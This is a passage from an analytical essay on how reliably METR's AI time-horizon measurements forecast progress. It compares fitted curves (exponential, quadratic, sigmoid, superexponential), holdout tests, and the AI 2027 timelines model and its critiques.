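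Someone choosing among the growth rates in METR's January table also had no test to show which would forecast best. Starting from Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, a year of growth gives 19 hours at the 2019–2025 rate, 37 hours at the post-2023 rate on version 1.1, and 93 hours at the post-2024 rate. The post-2023 rate came closest to 40 hours.

### When the ruler wears out

Time-horizon estimates have become less reliable as models have improved. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, few tasks in the set are longer than its 50 per cent time horizon, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task.

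The lengths of the long tasks are also mostly estimates. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of all 228 tasks that rely on an expert's estimate at 29 per cent. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* complains that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

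In a March 2026 note, METR examined how these problems affect the estimates, focusing on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the upper limit of the task set.

- METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through them crosses 50 per cent further out. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.
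- The logistic curve reacts strongly to failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35 per cent.
- About 80 per cent of estimated task lengths fall within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks in a noisy list tend to be there partly because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this might lower frontier horizons by 30 per cent, though METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60.
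- Without the 15 per cent of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

Almost all of these lower recent horizons and leave older ones unchanged, but they have little effect on the long-run slope. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. Cutting the last horizon by 35 per cent removes 0.6 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 5.0 months.

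The same corrections matter a lot over short windows. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every two months if Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, but every five or six months, not far from the old trend, if its horizon is 7.2 hours. The November numbers fit the lower estimate better, since working back from 40 hours at one doubling every 3.6 months gives between 6 and 7 hours for February. So the measurement that prompted Cotra's revision was probably too high, even though the revision was in the right direction.

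### Robust slopes and shaky levels

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum user's reanalysis published on 29 November, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

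If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the trend line on a logarithmic scale shifts without changing slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by about four months at the current doubling rate, or eight months at the old one.

An error that grows with task length does change the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger engineers may have timed the harder tasks, which the public data can't test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and METR would be understating recent progress. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the more general worry that researchers might be misjudging the length of long tasks, and therefore the speed-up in 2025. If the recorded times for long tasks were all double the true times and the rest were right, there would be five doublings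 instead of six between GPT-4o (about 5 minutes, May 2024) and Opus 4.5, and the doubling time would be 3.6 months instead of 3.0.

Changing the tasks also changes the slope of the trend. In version 1.1, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 releases fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. That is twice the largest change in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which kept the tasks and varied only the human times. METR attributed the difference to the new tasks' slightly different mix of difficulty. Quoting the reanalysis's 10 per cent figure as the uncertainty in the slope leaves out this larger source of error.

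Nguyen and Fithian found another way the measurement scale can distort the trend's slope. They allowed the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI models to be nonlinear, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated the speed-up usually dated to 2024. The flat stretch can't explain the later growth, because the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds four curves that fit equally well.

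### What METR thinks the trend supports

About nine months after the March 2025 paper, one of its main authors explained on METR's site what he thought people misunderstood about the time horizon. It is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It applies to software and research tasks, and is 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of five-hour tasks, so it can't be trusted with every task shorter than that. He also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent above the last record.

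He stood by two numbers, a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030. Yet the same article says that horizons had grown about sixfold since the paper, and a seven-month doubling time would have produced only 2.4-fold growth. The 2030 date now looks too late as well. A one-month horizon is only two doublings from 40 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would arrive in the middle of 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, it would arrive in early 2028, before the paper's range begins. For the 2030 forecast to come true, growth would have to slow to about one doubling a year.

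The November tasks may not be comparable to the old ones, and it is unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. Cotra suspects that the concept stops being meaningful for projects of several weeks, because people usually split them into shorter jobs. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any length. METR's author adds that the original tasks were all self-contained, while most month-long human work involves other people.

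The newest tasks partly test that kind of work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on coding because a program can check the answer, but this is much harder for judgement. An unbroken trend on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about progress on tasks that a program can't check.

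*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal use. Naam estimated METR-style 80 per cent horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and got 26.7 hours for the frontier at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared figures for the same models, his estimate was 33 times the company's own for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

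Much of that gap could be a difference in level. Kwa and colleagues had already found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, so a company that times tasks by its own staff will get much shorter horizons. Naam's horizons are also inferred from another index rather than measured by METR. But Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, METR's trend line will have been a good forecast for METR's tasks but a poor one for the work people wanted it to predict.

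## Can holdout tests tell which curve AI progress follows?

If a trend line proves too shallow, forecasters can refit its slope, as METR did. It is harder to tell whether a straight line on a logarithmic scale is the right shape. A slight upward bend or a distant ceiling may barely show in the data so far, yet it can determine where the trend will be in five years.

### Four curves that agree about the past

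Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's task results, each describing how the ability of AI models rises with their release date. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic and a power law can bend upwards, making each doubling come sooner than the last, and a saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average date on which each curve reaches a 50 per cent horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets. Moss links the 125-year figure to forecasts of when AI could automate coding.

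| Curve | Adjustable parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
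| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes about 10.6 doublings. The straight line takes 46 months to complete them, or 4.4 months each, while the quadratic takes 25 months. The gap between the dates the two curves predict therefore grows from ten months at the one-month horizon to more than two and a half years at the 125-year horizon.

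Moss compared the curves by a leave-one-out score. In effect, the analyst hides one result, fits the curve to everything else, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the fit gives to the hidden result. The score adds this up over all the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log P(\text{result } i \mid \text{all the other results}).$$

If a fitted curve gave an AI model an 80 per cent chance of solving a task and the model solved it, the result adds −0.22 to the curve's score. If the curve gave it a 50 per cent chance, the result adds −0.69. The four curves' scores were within about 6 points of one another. Over 3,000 results, for example, a gap of 6 points would mean that one curve gave the actual results probabilities about 0.2 per cent higher on average.

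This is a holdout test, but it provides little evidence about the future. When the hidden result is GPT-5's attempt at one task, the analyst can still roughly estimate GPT-5's ability from its attempts at the other tasks. The analyst also has results from AI models released before and after it. Any curve that runs through the middle of the existing data will predict the hidden result about equally well. A curve that fits the past can therefore score well even if its forecast for 2032 is absurd.

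Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly bent power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other, though the older AI models add a kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed the probabilities he had already given to that date. He concludes that "your priors rule here", which follows from Bayes' rule when the data are about equally probable under rival hypotheses.

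### A ceiling that AI models soon passed

The three curves in Moss's table that reach 125 years all assume that growth continues. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit a plateau just as well. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the horizons of 15 frontier AI models released between 2019 and November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The inflection point, after which a sigmoid's growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR also tried a sigmoid in its March 2025 paper, but put the inflection far in the future.

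Much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from the scale on which errors are measured. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm. If a curve misses GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours by 15 per cent, or about 21 minutes, that adds 29 to the mean squared error over 15 models, which is more than the sigmoid's entire error. If a curve predicts 40 seconds for an AI model whose horizon is four seconds, it is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.02. A curve's score on this scale therefore depends mostly on how well it fits the last few AI models, and its fit over the first five years hardly matters. METR's exponential was bound to score poorly because METR chose it to minimise error in the logarithm.

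The sigmoid also has a third parameter, its ceiling, which early data barely determine. Pearl and Reed's method of running a logistic curve through three equally spaced points shows how sensitive the ceiling is. If the values are $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the ceiling is

$$K = \frac{y_2^2\,(y_1+y_3) - 2\,y_1y_2y_3}{y_2^2 - y_1y_3}.$$

Suppose a horizon is 32 minutes in one year and 64 minutes in the next. The table shows the shape of the curve for different values in the third year.

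| Third value | Compared with steady doubling | What the curve does next |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% below | Levels off at 146 |
| 110 | 14% below | Levels off at 228 |
| 120 | 6% below | Levels off at 512 |
| 128 | Equal | Doubles every year for ever |
| 140 | 9% above | Reaches infinity two years later |

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a single AI model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Noise of that size could produce the result in any row of the table.

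Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They say they scored every curve on the data used to fit it because there were too few AI models to hold any out. They also say that their curves have more parameters than METR's and that the comparison of errors isn't fair. They wanted to expose the "fragility of existing forecasts", and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. They made that point, but they also say that the data don't support exponential growth even over short periods, and a lower error on the data used for fitting can't establish that.

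The curve failed almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. This one passed within about 20 minutes of every horizon used in the fit, including that of GPT-5, which came out two months after the inflection, so its ceiling was at most a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the newest AI model in the fit, already had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was shaky, but the week-long tasks that METR reported in November are far above any ceiling the curve allows. Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten essay recommends Lindy's law instead, put the paper first in a list of sigmoids that people had declared too early.

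Ge and colleagues also fitted a curve that multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. The basic sigmoid has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning one in June 2026. This curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. So far it has done no better than the simple sigmoid, since METR still found the horizon doubling every 3.6 months in November.

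To show why such a product might look exponential before it flattens, they prove a theorem about $k$ technologies whose inflections come at regular intervals of $\alpha$:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The product grows like $e^{kx}$ at first, more slowly between the first and last inflections, and hardly at all afterwards. This is because its growth rate is the sum of $1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)$ over the technologies, and each term drops from near 1 to 0 as that technology passes its inflection. With three technologies, the growth rate goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

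In the theorem the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's measured growth rate rose. The fitted version can allow for a rise because its reasoning term is zero until reasoning models appear. It then predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and Ge and colleagues say that we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field. The stacked S-curves discussed earlier have the same problem, because for growth to continue, each curve needs a successor that isn't in the past data.

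### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Scoring curves on later data is fairer than scoring them on the data used to fit them. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves on later data.

1. It chose four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It prepared each in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or by filling in a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.
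2. It picked eight curves. They were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend, and five curves that can only steepen or stay straight. The steepest of these reaches infinity at a finite date.
3. It compared the curves by expanding-window validation, scoring each fit on all the later data. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024.
4. It measured the errors at several lead times, but decided beforehand that six months would be the main one.
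5. It checked whether the winner depended on a few data points by dropping one observation, or a tenth of the daily values, and rerunning the comparison. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5 per cent of these reruns joined a set of "best-performing" curves.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On each measure, several of the steepening curves also did well, so Epoch AI says it can't pin down the growth rate. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best.

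Fixing the lead time in advance and reporting many versions of the analysis protect well against the search problems described earlier. The stability check is informal, as Epoch AI says, but it gives readers a rough idea of how close the comparison was. It doesn't add data, however. June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods, and the AI models in them come from the same few companies.

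The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, had already found the ECI's bend by searching for it, and had noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI could therefore enter a curve that splits the data at the right place. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models, so nobody fitting curves then would have thought to draw a separate line for them, and the data contained nothing from which to estimate one. The split curve can therefore do better only at later cutoffs, after the jump it describes. The contest is good evidence that the split describes what happened, but it doesn't show that an analyst using expanding windows would have seen the change coming, or would see the next one.

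Records set since the contest give a small test of the curves. Epoch AI published its report a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The next table shows three of the curves fitted to the 16 record scores that Epoch AI lists from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Eleven of those scores come from reasoning models.

| | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Record in mid-August 2026 | March 2031 |
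|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 161.7 | 162.5 | 162.5 | |
| Line through reasoning models only | 159.4 | 161.1 | 163.6 | 225 |
| One line through all 16 | 158.5 | 160.2 | 162.6 | 223 |
| Quadratic through all 16 | 162.5 | 165.3 | 169.5 | 335 |

For the two new records, the reasoning line was too low by 1.9 points on average and the quadratic too high by 1.8, so they tied. Both errors are smaller than the margin of about three points either way in Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for these scores. By mid-August no newer model had beaten Fable 5, and the quadratic was 7 points too high. Five months of new data were therefore enough to count against this particular quadratic, but not to choose between the two straight lines, which differ by only a point or two throughout.

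The holdout test would not have ruled out a gentler bend. A curve one third of the way from the single line to the quadratic would have been 2.4 points too high in August, which is within the uncertainty. In March 2031 it would be 37 points above the line, slightly more than the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the lead time, so a bend that moves a forecast by 1 point at six months moves it by 100 points at five years.

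### Held-out tasks and held-out time

Much of the recent work on METR's data holds out tasks, which shows how well a method predicts, for example, GPT-5's success on a task it hasn't tried. Forecasters want to know how AI models that don't exist yet will do, and holding out tasks doesn't test that.

In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian compared two new methods, which let the relationship between human time and difficulty curve, with the version of METR's approach that had the best record. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each method to four groups, scored its predictions on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They kept similar tasks in the same group so that a method couldn't do well on a task because it had been fitted to a similar one. Both new methods beat METR's on all 12 of the paper's scores.

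This is close to the conditions in which holdout tests work best, because there are many families and it is reasonable to treat them as draws from one pool. The result is good evidence that the new methods estimate horizons better, especially for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where most of the gain occurred. For the strongest AI models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

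None of this tests the trend over time, because release dates play no part in the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each AI model that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, so the trend isn't an artifact of one way of estimating horizons. But a forecaster can be sure of every point on the chart and still not know which curve future progress will follow.

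Even for existing AI models, held-out tasks only partly show which method estimates horizons best. METR compared about a dozen ways of turning task results into horizons by hiding one task family at a time and predicting its results. The method that predicted best gave every AI model the same slope, meaning that success falls equally fast with task length, but several others did similarly well. Few tasks were long enough to settle the disagreement over Claude Opus 4.6's horizon described earlier.

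Longer tasks could also change the measured trend even if AI models kept improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty barely rises with the time humans need between 2 and 30 minutes, and that it could also rise unusually slowly or quickly above 30 hours, where METR's earlier tasks stopped. If it rose slowly there, progress would appear to accelerate. Tasks held out from the existing set can't reveal this, because none of them is long enough.

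### The curve in AI 2027

The choice of curve has had its largest public effect through *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task and is much faster and cheaper. One of the group's methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to the length such a system would need. It gave 45 per cent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, not counting any speedup from AI helping with research.

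If the first doubling takes $t_1$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take

$$t_1\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots) = \frac{t_1}{1-d}$$

months. With the group's median figures of 4.5 months and $d = 0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The next table shows how little the early doublings tell us about $d$.

| $d$ | Time for the first four doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
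|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 18.0 months | Never |
| 0.95 | 16.7 months | 90 months |
| 0.92 | 16.0 months | 56 months |
| 0.90 | 15.5 months | 45 months |

The horizon doubles four times between 15 minutes and 4 hours. The forecasts for $d = 0.90$ and $d = 0.95$ differ by about five weeks on when it reaches 4 hours, while a factor-of-two error in one AI model's horizon shifts that date by about four months. A holdout test on that record therefore could not tell the two values apart, although $d = 0.95$ has the horizon becoming infinite nearly four years later than $d = 0.90$.

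In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic called titotal objected that the group had assumed this shape without good evidence, that many other curves fitted METR's data, and that the curve matched past progress poorly when extended backwards. The critic also pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on today's horizon. If AI models could manage only tasks of a few nanoseconds, the formula would still put that date 45 months away.

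AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that many curves fit the past, that the group's thinking about the curve's shape was underdeveloped when it published, and that the group spent little time considering other functions. But it defends the upward bend, which it says should have had more than 45 per cent weight. The group bases this on two arguments about what horizons mean, and treats the recent speed-up in the data as weak evidence.

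One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential if such a system ever arrives. The other argument is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI system that has these skills for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier.

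I find the first argument sound but much too weak. It applies only if an AI system arrives that outdoes people at tasks of every length, which is close to the event the forecast is meant to date. It also shows only that the curve must bend at some point. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon was several years long and then shoot up, which the group calls conceivable but unlikely. The second argument bears on when the bend begins, but its numbers come from intuition. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, judged how much harder some doublings were than others without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a $d$ of about 0.93, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 0.7. The group kept the simple formula and set $d$ to 0.92 for its next version, partly because 0.7 fit the past poorly.

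The group replies to the nanosecond objection that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is should depend on how capable the AI models already are. This removes the absurdity, but it also means that the forecast depends entirely on the current doubling time and $d$.

The poor match with the past came mostly from a programming error. With the error fixed, the upward-bending curve matched the earlier time horizons much better, and the exponential matched them worse. The AI Futures Project says that it "got lucky", because nobody had run this check before publication. A match that nobody tuned for is some evidence for the curve, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of overfitting. But it is a match to one noisy series, and the table above shows that values of $d$ that imply very different futures match such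 a series about equally well. Correcting this error and other problems that critics and the group found moved the median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

A year later the forecasters moved the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all of them expect that in 2027 AI systems will do research better than a team of the best human researchers working without AI, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their simulation had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. This real-time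 forecast was too slow, though the miss is smaller if the lower figure that METR obtained by including other companies' models is nearer the truth.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for such AI researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering the simulated futures is a legitimate use of new evidence, but it bases the forecast on runs that had been very unlikely in the August simulation. The simulation's assumptions about how progress speeds up haven't changed, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about which assumptions had been wrong.
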